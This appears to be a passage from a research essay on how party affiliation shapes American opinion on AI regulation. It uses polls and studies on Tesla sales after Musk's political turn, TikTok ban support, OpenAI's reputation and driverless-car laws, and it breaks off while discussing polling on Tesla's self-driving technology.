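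In May, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly interviewed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News and asked whether regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% chose the public interest. Answers differed more by age than by party, with 66% of voters under 30 choosing the public interest, compared with 88% of those 65 and over.

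The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a Washington group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked 1,007 likely voters in June about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports 68% support. Trump had signed an order earlier that month asking developers to submit models for review voluntarily, which may have made the idea easier for Republicans to accept. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports a separate AIPI result on whether the industry needs regulatory guardrails to remain safe. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, asked whether they prioritised safety or innovation.

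| Poll | What respondents favoured or agreed with | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech.co, AIPI survey | The industry needs regulatory guardrails | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Balara, Fox News poll | Public interest ahead of innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| *Trump and AI* | Safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Miami Herald, AIPI poll | Formal review of the most advanced models | 76% | 64% | 12 |
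| Navigator Research | More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |

The gaps are smallest on questions that offer something few people would refuse, such as safety. Sampling error alone can produce gaps of five or six points, so the first two rows may show no real disagreement. The gap is wider on questions about what the government would do, and widest on those that ask people to judge what it has done. In early 2026, answering "too little" meant criticizing the Trump administration, which some Republicans may have hesitated to do. Others may have thought the existing rules were nearly enough. The polls also differ in date, sample and method, so the ordering is only suggestive.

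A poll's sponsor can influence the result through the wording that introduces a question. One question in the June poll (AIPI, 2026) began by explaining that government tests would check whether AI could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. That list gives respondents a reason to favour testing that they might not have thought of themselves.

*Trump and AI* allows a better comparison, because it asked the same people about aims and about the president. Only 7 points separated the parties on putting safety first, but 36 points separated them on Trump's handling of AI policy, with 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approving. Loyalty overriding a shared preference could explain this, but the Republicans who approved could also all be people who believed that Trump mostly prioritised safety (28% of Republicans) or who wanted innovation first themselves (18%). The 42% of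 Republicans who were unsure what they thought of his AI policy apparently had no settled party line to follow, though 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president.

Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Among Democrats, 73% thought she would, compared with 8% of Republicans, a gap of 65 points. Most of that gap surely reflects opinions of Harris and Trump, but it was the narrowest among the eight policy areas in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI regulation, 24% of respondents expected the two to do about the same, more than on any other issue.

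### Jobs and beliefs about who loses

Some of the difference between the parties comes from where their supporters work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found in Gallup's panel of American workers that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, and it reversed when comparing people in the same occupation and industry.

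To see how this can happen, suppose that 40% of office workers and 10% of warehouse workers use AI often, whatever their party, and that two-thirds of Democrats but only half of Republicans work in offices. Then 30% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans would be frequent users, even though party itself has no effect on use. The pattern is also specific to work. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about any use in the past month, 25% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats reported using AI almost every day.

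Through 2025, Bloom and Makridis found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans in how likely they thought AI was to displace them from their jobs. By early 2026 a gap of 4.2 points had appeared, and differences in education and occupation did not explain it. In Annenberg's survey from the same months, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or hours to AI. The timing fits a political cause, but a 4.2-point gap in a single quarter is weak evidence for one.

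Borwein, Magistro and colleagues examined such beliefs more closely in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a preprint since published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and lose from AI: whether prices would fall, whether products would improve, and whether AI would help workers do their jobs or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of respondent types whose typical answers together best reproduce the data. This grouped people by their beliefs, without using their party or income.

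*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes two opposed groups among the four types. Optimists expect AI to assist workers, and expect businesses to pass on the benefits in lower prices and better products. People in the threatened group expect companies to replace human skills to save money, and expect consumers to suffer as well. The threatened group favours policies that delay or prevent job loss, which might include heavy regulation or bans on some systems, while optimists favour helping workers adapt, for instance through retraining.

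Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs already divided voters along existing party lines. Dolan attributes this to people applying their party's general outlook on labour and business to the new subject and adopting their leaders' view. That may be right, but people who already fear being replaced may also choose the party that warns of it, in which case their belief would not have come from the party.

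The study is relevant to selective concern mostly because it offers an alternative explanation. Someone who wants to restrict software that replaces office staff but not software that helps doctors read scans may have a consistent theory of which AI harms workers.

### Officials and the making of party sides

Voters can follow a party only if it has taken a position, and in 2026 voters didn't clearly favor either party on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%, while the other 29% saw no difference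 or gave no opinion.

*How new issues become polarized*, by Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, identifies four triggers that divide the parties over a new issue like AI. The first is how people define the problem. Describing AI as a cause of racial bias in policing brings in an old dispute, while describing it as something new may not. The second is the policy tool, since a broad mandate raises the question of how large government should be, which a narrow rule for one industry may avoid. The third is who takes part. Legislators in both parties tend to accept academics as neutral, but a civil rights group or a technology executive can provoke the opposing party. The fourth is the policy area the bill ends up in. Earlier work cited in the paper found bipartisan support among local policymakers for using AI in disaster planning, but partisan division in the states over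 consumer protection.

Sponsors who understand this can choose the policy area where their proposal will meet least resistance, which Jacobson and the Schiffs call subsystem shopping. This worked while AI had no fixed policy area. They argue that agreement shrank once AI became attached to subjects already associated with one party, lobbying became better organised, and proposals shifted from soft measures to binding ones.

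The evidence for early agreement between the parties is limited in two ways. The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from only 129 offices (about 2%) in 44 states, though the sample resembled the full population apart from a slight excess of Republicans. Their case studies, from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, cover only laws that passed between 2019 and 2022, and bills that split the parties are more likely to be missing because they are more likely to have failed. On the other hand, the researchers chose laws that imposed real regulation over ones that only created task forces, which made agreement harder to find.

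Some partisan division over AI regulation appeared early. Among local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023, Republicans were already less supportive of it, before the administration changed and before opinions of AI companies split by party. A general preference for lighter government explains this better than loyalty to any firm. Republican voters, however, were more worried about AI than Democratic voters in 2023. If solution aversion had been strong, Republicans' dislike of regulation should have led them to play down the danger. The comparison is loose because voters and officials are different people, but it suggests that Republicans could worry about AI without wanting government to deal with it.

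Officials' views are an unreliable guide to public opinion. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* used parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, and found systematic differences in what the two groups thought AI would do to firms, consumers and workers.

### Ideology in other countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found no sign that people on the right outside the United States resist AI rules, which might be expected if dislike of regulation drives the American gap. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Average support was above the midpoint in all seven countries. It was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk, knew more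 about it, or were older, richer or better educated. Left–right ideology, trust in government and occupation made no significant difference.

They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two invented proposals. The proposals' features vary randomly and independently, so researchers can measure how much each one affects the choice. Here the proposals could aim at safety or innovation, put governments or technology firms in charge, and work nationally or internationally. Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature. Ideology did not affect these choices either.

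This conflicts less with the American polls than it seems to. The ideology result pools all seven countries, and only 2,012 of the 14,239 respondents were American, so a link confined to the United States could disappear in the average. Left–right ideology is also not the same as party, and American Democrats and Republicans barely differ on broad statements like "AI requires regulation." Americans in the experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules, which matches the Fox News poll in May, where 51% favoured coordinating with other countries and 49% favoured acting alone. The total in that poll was nearly even because six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

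Germany provides a counterexample. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the German government commissioned in June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on which parties people intended to vote for and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The researchers used a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers depend on which others. They found the link between politics and opinions about AI in the data, but they assumed its direction by setting up the model so that politics could influence those opinions but not the reverse.

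### What "more regulation" leaves open

People who agree that AI needs regulating may want different regulators. When Navigator Research asked respondents to pick the three bodies they would most trust with the job, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies and 21% an international organisation. But when Verasight, a polling company, asked who should be primarily responsible for AI's safety, 43% answered the companies that develop it, and companies were the top answer in both parties. These results are compatible, since people can expect a firm to keep its product safe without trusting it to write the rules, but supporters of opposite policies could each cite one of them.

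Opinion divides further when people are asked to consider the possible downside of caution. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid advancement meant to keep ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). In a Politico poll the following September, 63% saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, yet respondents were split on slowing down if the country might fall behind (Goddard, 2026). Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A Republican who accepts the danger but opposes a slowdown may be weighing that danger against a Chinese advantage, rather than denying the risk or showing loyalty to a company.

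Few voters have made AI a priority. In October 2026, 21% of Navigator's respondents placed it among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% named inflation and the cost of living. People who hold a preference loosely may drop it when a politician they trust opposes a particular bill.

Majority support for regulation in both parties does not rule out selective concern either. In the invented example of Alder and Birch, Democrats and Republicans were each 20 points more likely to want an outside test of the chatbot whose founder funded the other side. Averaged over both firms and both failure rates, about 73% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans wanted the test. Navigator's real figures for "more regulation" are almost the same, at 74% and 61%.

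## How opinion of Tesla, TikTok and OpenAI shifted by party

Researchers can't randomly assign a real company a Democratic or a Republican founder, as the pollster did with Alder and Birch, so the closest substitute is a company whose political associations changed while its product stayed much the same. In 2021, Democrats and Republicans differed only mildly in their opinions of Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. By 2025 he was a leading figure in a Republican administration. Donald Trump tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020 and began defending it in 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fits less well because its products changed a great deal while opinion of it was splitting by party.

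Liking a firm, buying from it, thinking its product is dangerous and wanting the government to restrict it are four different things, and only the last two are concern about risk. A driver who replaces a Tesla with another make out of anger at Musk may still think Teslas are safe. Most of the evidence on Tesla and OpenAI is about liking and buying. Pollsters repeatedly asked about danger and a ban only for TikTok.

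### Musk's politics and Tesla's image

*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) cites NBC polls on Musk himself. In August 2021, 28% of Democrats viewed him negatively and 21% positively; among Republicans, 17% viewed him negatively and 30% positively. By March 2025, 92% of Democrats had a negative view and 75% of Republicans a positive one. In between, Musk bought Twitter, laid off many of its staff and loosened its moderation of extremist posts. He then gave about $300 million to Republican campaigns in 2024 and led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the new administration's cost-cutting body.

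Much of the Republican warming to Musk came late. In early 2025, 70% of Republicans liked him, twice the share in November 2023 (Nieves, 2025, *Poll shows Musk, Tesla are polarizing car buyers*). Over the same period, the share of Democrats who viewed him unfavourably rose 30 points to 76%. The poll had only 600 respondents, but these changes are well beyond sampling error.

Feelings about Musk carried over to his cars. AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025) reports that in June 2025 only about a third of Americans had a favourable view of Tesla, compared with about six in ten for Ford and General Motors and 72% for Toyota. Republicans liked Tesla more than Democrats did. The partisan gap was much smaller for Ford and General Motors, and there was none for Toyota, so a general partisan difference over carmakers cannot explain the gap over Tesla.

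All these polls measure how much people like a brand. Northeastern University reports that three political scientists who found the parties had diverged over Tesla's brand conceded that a brand's image and people's willingness to consider buying it are different from actual purchases.

### Tesla sales in Democratic and Republican counties

Gillingham and colleagues used sales records instead of polls. For each US county and each month from March 2020 to April 2025, they divided the number of new electric and hybrid cars registered by the number of vehicles in the county. They measured a county's politics by the Democratic share of the two-party vote, averaged over the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They split the period at October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter.

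They first used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how Tesla sales changed after October 2022 in more Democratic and more Republican counties. Anything that affects both kinds of county equally, such as an ageing range of models, cancels out. State subsidies do too, because the researchers compared counties within the same state. But the method requires sales in the two kinds of county to have been moving in parallel beforehand. Until October 2022, they were growing faster in Democratic counties, probably because environmentally minded buyers were turning to electric cars. The pattern then reversed, which indicates the direction in which opinion moved but not how many sales Tesla lost.

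To estimate the number, the researchers first assumed that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. The table shows how much monthly purchases per 10,000 vehicles changed from one month to the next in a hypothetical county where everyone votes Democratic, relative to one where everyone votes Republican.

| Period | Teslas | Other electric cars and hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2022 | +0.147 | +0.171 |
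| After October 2022 | −0.048 | +0.361 |
| Change in the trend | −0.195 | +0.191 |

The researchers attribute the change in the Tesla trend to Musk. The estimated effect grows each month and is smaller where Democrats make up a smaller share of voters. In a county with 100,000 vehicles where 60% of voters are Democrats, the estimated loss by April 2025, 30 months after Musk bought Twitter, is 0.195 × 30 × 0.6 = 3.5 Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles, or 35 a month countywide. Other electric cars and hybrids gained almost exactly as much as Tesla lost, which suggests that nearly everyone Musk put off bought a rival's car.

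Their second method does not rely on a straight-line trend. In each county and month, they subtracted sales of other electric cars and hybrids from sales of Teslas, and compared Democratic and Republican counties as before. The subtraction would remove any general rise in Democrats' interest in electric cars. This time the two groups' trends before October 2022 were close to parallel, especially in the final year. A buyer who switches from Tesla to a rival changes the difference by two, because Tesla loses a sale and the rival gains one, so the researchers halved their results. If some of the lost buyers had bought no electric or hybrid car at all, the loss to Tesla would be larger than they calculated.

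Both methods measure how Democrats' purchases changed relative to Republicans'. To turn that into a national total, the researchers assumed that Musk's politics had no effect on Republican purchases. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 71% of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they did not own a Tesla or would not consider one, and 2% said he was a reason in favour. Among Republican voters, 7% said he was a reason against and 3% a reason in favour. Using these answers in place of the assumption changed the estimated loss by less than a tenth.

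Tesla lost an estimated 1.02 million sales between October 2022 and April 2025 by the straight-line method and 1.26 million by the second method. Without Musk's politics, it would have sold 67 to 83% more cars. His politics also raised sales of other electric cars and hybrids by 17 to 22%. The effect grew over time, and by early 2025 Tesla's monthly sales would have been around 150% higher without it.

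### Doubts about the size of the effect

Industry analysts were sceptical of the Yale estimate, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025), which reports that Tesla's US sales peaked at around 671,000 in 2023. Tesla sold about 1.5 million cars in the period studied, or roughly 600,000 a year. Adding the estimated lost sales gives between 1 and 1.1 million a year, far above the 2023 peak. Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for even higher sales and was still building factories and delivery centres when demand flattened. His reply answers the objection that Tesla could not have made the cars, but it does not show that a million more people wanted one.

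The table gives another reason to doubt the estimate. Three-quarters of the estimated change in Tesla's trend (0.147 of 0.195) is the end of earlier growth in Democratic counties, and only a quarter is an actual decline relative to Republican ones. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether that growth would have continued. CleanTechnica's *Study Showing Elon Musk Politics Cost Tesla 1 Million Sales Is Wrong* lists reasons it might not have: stale models, stronger competition, and the fact that many people who wanted a Tesla already had one. These causes cancel out only if they affected both kinds of county equally. Democratic counties had bought more Teslas per vehicle all along, so they would probably run out of new customers sooner, and rivals' new electric models would probably sell mostly there too. The second method doesn't solve this problem, because a Democrat who leaves Tesla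 for a better rival looks the same in the data as one who leaves because of Musk.

CleanTechnica thought a loss of a million cars sounded about right, despite its headline. The timing also supports a political cause, since the decline appeared to speed up in the last months of 2024, when Musk campaigned for Trump. Market saturation would probably not follow an election calendar. Musk almost certainly drove Democratic buyers away from Tesla, but the figure of a million cars is much less certain.

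Evidence from Germany avoids some of these problems. In December 2024 Musk endorsed the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert (2026), in *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour*, compared Tesla registrations across 400 districts before and after the endorsement. Registrations had previously moved in parallel in districts with many and few AfD voters, so the estimate did not depend on extending an earlier trend. After the endorsement, sales rose by about 18% in districts with a one-standard-deviation higher AfD vote, relative to the others. In the quarter of districts where the AfD was strongest, the relative rise was 30%, or only about two cars a month per district. Repeating the calculation with false endorsement dates one and two years earlier showed no effect.

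Tesla still lost sales overall. Buggle and colleagues estimate that it sold about 13,000 fewer cars in Germany in the first half of 2025 than it otherwise would have, or half that number if every lost buyer chose another electric car. This figure is weaker evidence than the comparison of districts because it relies on other brands' sales to infer what Tesla would have sold. Musk held no office in Germany, but he was running DOGE during the same months, and some Germans may have been reacting to that.

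A survey experiment by Alexandra Flores and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the Tesla name. It randomly assigned people to questions about buying either an electric vehicle or a Tesla, according to PsyPost's *Elon Musk's political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals*. Liberals were less willing to buy the Tesla, and the difference depended on what they thought of Musk. Conservatives did not become noticeably keener on Teslas as Musk moved towards them politically, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* (2025). Democrats liked electric cars but disliked Musk, while the opposite was true of Republicans. Flores and colleagues suggest that one disliked feature puts people off more than one liked feature attracts them.

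Buying a Tesla helps make Musk richer, and he spends his money on elections. People who oppose his politics can therefore refuse to buy one without believing anything false about the car.

### Republicans after the break with Trump

In March 2025 Trump sat in a Tesla at the White House and said he would buy one as a "show of support", which was a clear party cue. Republicans liked the brand more by then, but Michigan Public's *Elon Musk is winning Republican fans. Can Tesla win them over, too?* (2025) reports that Tesla's new admirers were less likely to consider an electric car than the people Musk had driven away.

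Trump and Musk fell out publicly in June, partly over the Republican tax and spending bill. Polling during the quarrel found that 57% of Americans disliked Musk, about the same as in April. By the start of July, however, Republicans were 11 percentage points less likely to buy a Tesla than in April, according to a survey of 8,000 consumers described in *Consumer perception of Tesla plummets among both Democrats and Republicans* (Hoffman, 2025). Almost every electric-car maker had become less popular over the same three months, so the quarrel probably does not explain the whole drop. InsideEVs reported from the same research project that Tesla's positivity score had fallen to −10 and that neither party's supporters now reliably liked the company.

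Democrats did not return to Tesla after Musk's alliance with Trump ended. *Republican opposition to EVs may be softening, poll finds* (Ferris, 2026) reports that in a November 2025 poll of 600 voters, Democrats were still angry with Musk, while Republicans' hostility to electric cars in general may have been easing. If cultural cognition explained opinion of Tesla, Republican views should have stayed fairly steady through the summer, since neither the cars nor anyone's values had changed much. Republican opinion of the company instead fell within three months, which suggests that many Republicans had been judging it by Musk's standing with Trump. Democrats, whose dislike of Musk outlasted the alliance, had other reasons for it, including his record at DOGE.

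### A rule that helped Tesla

In May 2025 the same research project asked about electric car policy. Several US rules require electric cars to make up a certain share of a carmaker's sales, and companies that exceed their target can sell credits to those that fall short. Tesla, which makes only electric cars, has been a major seller of these credits. Democrats still supported requirements to sell more electric cars, but 56% opposed the trade in credits and 20% supported it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk turns anti-Tesla Democrats off to EV policies*. The pollster, Evan Roth Smith, said Democrats were turning against any policy that seemed to benefit Musk.

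He may be right, but the figures could have an explanation unrelated to Tesla. Voters who want every carmaker to build electric cars have a reason to dislike a rule that lets some pay another company to do it for them. The article gives no earlier figure for the same question, so we can't tell how much opinion changed, if it did. A stronger test would be to tell half the respondents that Tesla earns money from the credits, without telling the other half.

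Even if Roth Smith is right, these Democrats opposed a benefit for a firm they disliked, which is different from exaggerating a danger. The Tesla evidence so far doesn't show whether people came to think its cars were less safe. Opinion on the safety of its driverless taxis is more relevant to that question.

### Support for banning TikTok

Trump's first administration tried to ban TikTok in 2020, arguing that the Chinese government could use its data to track and blackmail Americans. *Trump's TikTok ban reversal comes after meeting megadonor* (Kim and Ibssa, 2024) reports that he changed his mind in March 2024, as the House of Representatives was about to vote on a bill that could block the app. Days earlier, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's TikTok flip-flop* (2024), he had publicly praised Jeff Yass, a Republican donor with a large stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. President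 Biden signed the bill into law that April, requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban.

If Republicans follow Trump on such matters, their support for a TikTok ban should have dropped after March 2024, while Democratic support held steady or rose. Pew Research Center asked in four surveys, "Would you support or oppose the U.S. government banning TikTok?" The totals come from Pew's *Internet Topline* (2025). The party figures come from McClain and Dawson's *Support for a U.S. TikTok ban continues to decline* (2024) for the first and third surveys, Fox Business' *New poll shows dramatic drop in support for banning TikTok* for the second, and McClain's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025) for the last.

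| Share supporting a ban | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 60% | 43% | 17 |
| September–October 2023 | 38% | 50% | 29% | 21 |
| July–August 2024, after Trump's reversal | 32% | 42% | 24% | 18 |
| February–March 2025, after he took office | 34% | 39% | 30% | 9 |

Most of the fall in support came before Trump changed his position. In the six months after March 2023, support dropped 10 points among Republicans and 14 among Democrats. Between the second and third surveys, which came before and after his reversal, it dropped another eight points among Republicans and five among Democrats. That three-point difference is too small to credit to Trump with any confidence. PolitiFact observed that his change of position seemed to mirror public opinion, so he may have been following voters.

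The last interval fits the party-cue account better. TikTok went offline for 12 hours in January 2025 when the law took effect, and Trump took credit for bringing it back. By the next survey, Democratic support for a ban had risen six points, Republican support had fallen another three, and the partisan gap had halved. A few weeks earlier, Soler and Schaffner (2025) had predicted in *A lot of Democrats might agree with Trump about TikTok* that Republicans would come to like TikTok more and Democrats would come to like it less, as had happened with Twitter after Musk bought it. The shift was modest, though, and Republicans still supported a ban more than Democrats did.

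Something other than Trump reduced support for banning TikTok in both parties from 2023 onwards. Growth in the number of users, who rarely want a ban, does not seem to explain the decline. Pew Research Center's *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) reports that 33% of adults used the app in both 2023 and 2024, and that support fell from 60% to 42% among non-users and from 19% to 10% among users. The share of people with no opinion rose from 28% in March 2023 to 39% in summer 2024, while opposition rose only from 22% to 28%. That looks more like fading alarm than a campaign by either party to defend the app.

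Pew also found that the share of Republicans who considered TikTok a threat to national security fell from 70% to 54% between May 2023 and early 2025, while the share of Democrats fell from 53% to 46%. The share calling it a major threat fell from 41% to 25% among Republicans and stayed at about a fifth among Democrats. Concern fell more among Republicans, as the party-cue account predicts, but with no survey in between, it is unclear how much of the drop came before Trump's reversal.

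### Banning TikTok or selling it

Pew asked only about a ban, and support is much higher when a question mentions a sale. An ABC News/Ipsos poll in spring 2024 found that 53% backed a ban if TikTok was not sold to a non-Chinese company. Its question also included critics' fears of Chinese spying and misinformation, and TikTok's denial. In the Cooperative Election Study, a very large academic survey taken before the 2024 election, nearly 70% of Republicans and half of Democrats favoured a ban unless the app was sold to an American company. Trump had come out against a ban more than six months earlier, but most Republicans had not followed him on this version of the question.

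In September 2025 the administration announced a deal to move TikTok's American business to mostly non-Chinese owners. Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 78% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats favoured it. The gap looks less partisan when compared with the 2024 survey. Republicans wanted Chinese owners out in 2024 and supported a deal to remove them in 2025, while Democrats were split both times. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but a Republican could have supported the law under Biden and the deal under Trump without changing their beliefs about the app.

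The parties' reasons differed as well. Among people who still wanted a TikTok ban in 2025, 81% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats named Chinese ownership as a major reason, while 64% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans named inaccurate information. More than 80% of both named the security of users' data. A sale to American investors addresses the concern about ownership but may not reduce misinformation, so Democrats who cared most about misinformation had less to gain from the deal, regardless of who negotiated it.

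### OpenAI's reputation

In the Axios Harris Poll 100 of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. Axios reported that the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026. It also widened for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X (formerly Twitter). John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, said that big technology companies had leaned left in the rankings for a decade and that the AI firms, apart from Anthropic, had since moved to the right.

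The score measures reputation, which is closest to how much people like a company. Its points are not percentages of people, so OpenAI's 12 points cannot be compared with a 12-point gap in a poll on regulation. A widening gap could mean that Democrats' opinions worsened, Republicans' improved, or both, though the same poll's results for AI companies as a whole suggest both.

Fear for jobs is another possible reason. ChatGPT could do far more of an office worker's job in 2026 than in 2024, and 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. Most of that gap must come from something other than age, although Axios suggests that age is part of the explanation because younger voters lean Democratic and worry more about entry-level jobs. Fear of harm ranged from 33% among millennials to 42% among Generation Z, with older people in between. Even if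 every Democrat belonged to Generation Z and every Republican were a millennial, the gap would be nine points, only one more than the actual gap, and the real parties are far more mixed by age.

The parties differed by only one point on Anthropic, which sells much the same kind of product as OpenAI and had quarrelled with the Trump administration a few months earlier. If fear for jobs had driven Democrats away from OpenAI, it should have driven them away from Anthropic too. The contrast suggests that each firm's relations with the government affected its score, although the companies also differ in size, fame and public stance on safety.

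These scores don't measure whether people who think less of OpenAI also want tighter rules for it. Some Democrats who dislike the company may want them, while others may distrust the officials who would write them, as most Democrats did by early 2026.

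## Laws on driverless cars

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, are a better test of concern about risk than car sales, because two firms with very different political reputations sell a similar service and governments must decide whether to allow it. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, when Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, already ran a much larger service. People who judge a service by the firm behind it should want to restrict one more than the other. People who worry about crashes should do so only if the safety records differ, and people who worry about drivers' jobs should object to both.

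### The law in late 2026

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of driverless cars. The main attempt to write one, the SELF DRIVE Act, started as a joint draft by Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The bill would set national safety standards, let manufacturers leave out steering wheels, and bar states from making or enforcing their own laws on driverless cars (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). In February 2026 a House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was still unsure whether the House committee would reach agreement or the Senate would take up the subject.

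The Trump administration, which favours the industry, has been changing the rules on driverless cars without waiting for Congress. It wants to loosen the rules on how the cars are built and tighten those on how they drive. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* covers a proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that officials were also drafting safety requirements for how the cars behave on the road, in response to mishaps.

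For now the states decide whether driverless taxis may operate. Texas and Florida allow them and bar cities from regulating them. HealthDay (2026) lists ten cities with Waymo service, all in California, Arizona, Texas, Florida and Georgia, and eight are in states with Republican legislatures. New York, Massachusetts and Illinois, all Democratic states, have kept driverless taxis out. In Illinois, a bill for a pilot programme had stalled by November 2026 as rideshare drivers warned of job losses, according to *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026).

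Climate and union strength could also explain this partisan-looking map. All ten cities have mild winters, and driverless cars are still unproven in snow. Unions are stronger in New York and Illinois than in Texas or Florida. If voters' party loyalties produced the pattern, Democratic and Republican voters should also disagree about driverless cars.

### Opinion by party

Public opinion on driverless cars once divided along political lines, though in the opposite direction from the map. Yilang Peng's *The ideological divide in public perceptions of self-driving cars* (2020) analysed a nationally representative panel of Americans and found that conservatives and Republicans were more concerned about the cars than liberals and Democrats, and more in favour of restrictive regulation. Social conservatism accounted for most of the gap. People who knew more about the cars, or about science generally,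 worried less, but knowledge made less difference among social conservatives. Castelo and Ward later found that conservatives trusted AI less, which fits this result.

Little of that gap remained by May 2026, when YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 adult citizens about the technology without naming a company.

| Share who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Are very or somewhat worried about driverless cars | 67% | 69% |
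| Think a car driven by an average person is safer to ride in | 66% | 68% |
| Expect a negative effect on the job market | 42% | 42% |
| Oppose allowing driverless taxis in their city or town | 52% | 47% |
| Want driverless cars more regulated | 76% | 66% |

The poll included about 400 Democrats and 320 Republicans, so chance could produce a gap of up to about nine points. Only the ten-point gap on regulation is large enough to take seriously. It is in the opposite direction from Peng's and slightly smaller than the 13-point gap that Navigator Research found on regulating AI in general. Democrats are no more worried about driverless cars than Republicans are, but they are more willing to have the government regulate them, as they are with AI in general.

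Views on driverless cars differ more by age, gender and region than by party. Among people aged 65 and over, 73% wanted driverless cars "much more regulated", compared with 30% of those under 30. Women were more likely than men to oppose local robotaxis (59% to 43%), as were people in the Northeast compared with those in the West (61% to 42%).

Experience may explain part of the regional difference. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) found that 40% of people who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had not. In a University of Texas survey of 8,567 people, the TBD National Center found that past experience was the strongest predictor of comfort. But people who are afraid of driverless cars are unlikely to book a ride in one, so some of the riders were surely comfortable beforehand. The nanotechnology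 polls had the same problem, since the people who knew most about the technology had been less fearful to begin with.

### Asking about Tesla by name

The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report (EVIR), a market research group behind several of the polls on Tesla's reputation, also asked about the company's self-driving technology. The consultancy Slingshot Strategies conducted EVIR's polling. Shortly before Tesla's launch, 67% of respondents were concerned about autonomous vehicles and 18% were excited, Sherwood News reported.

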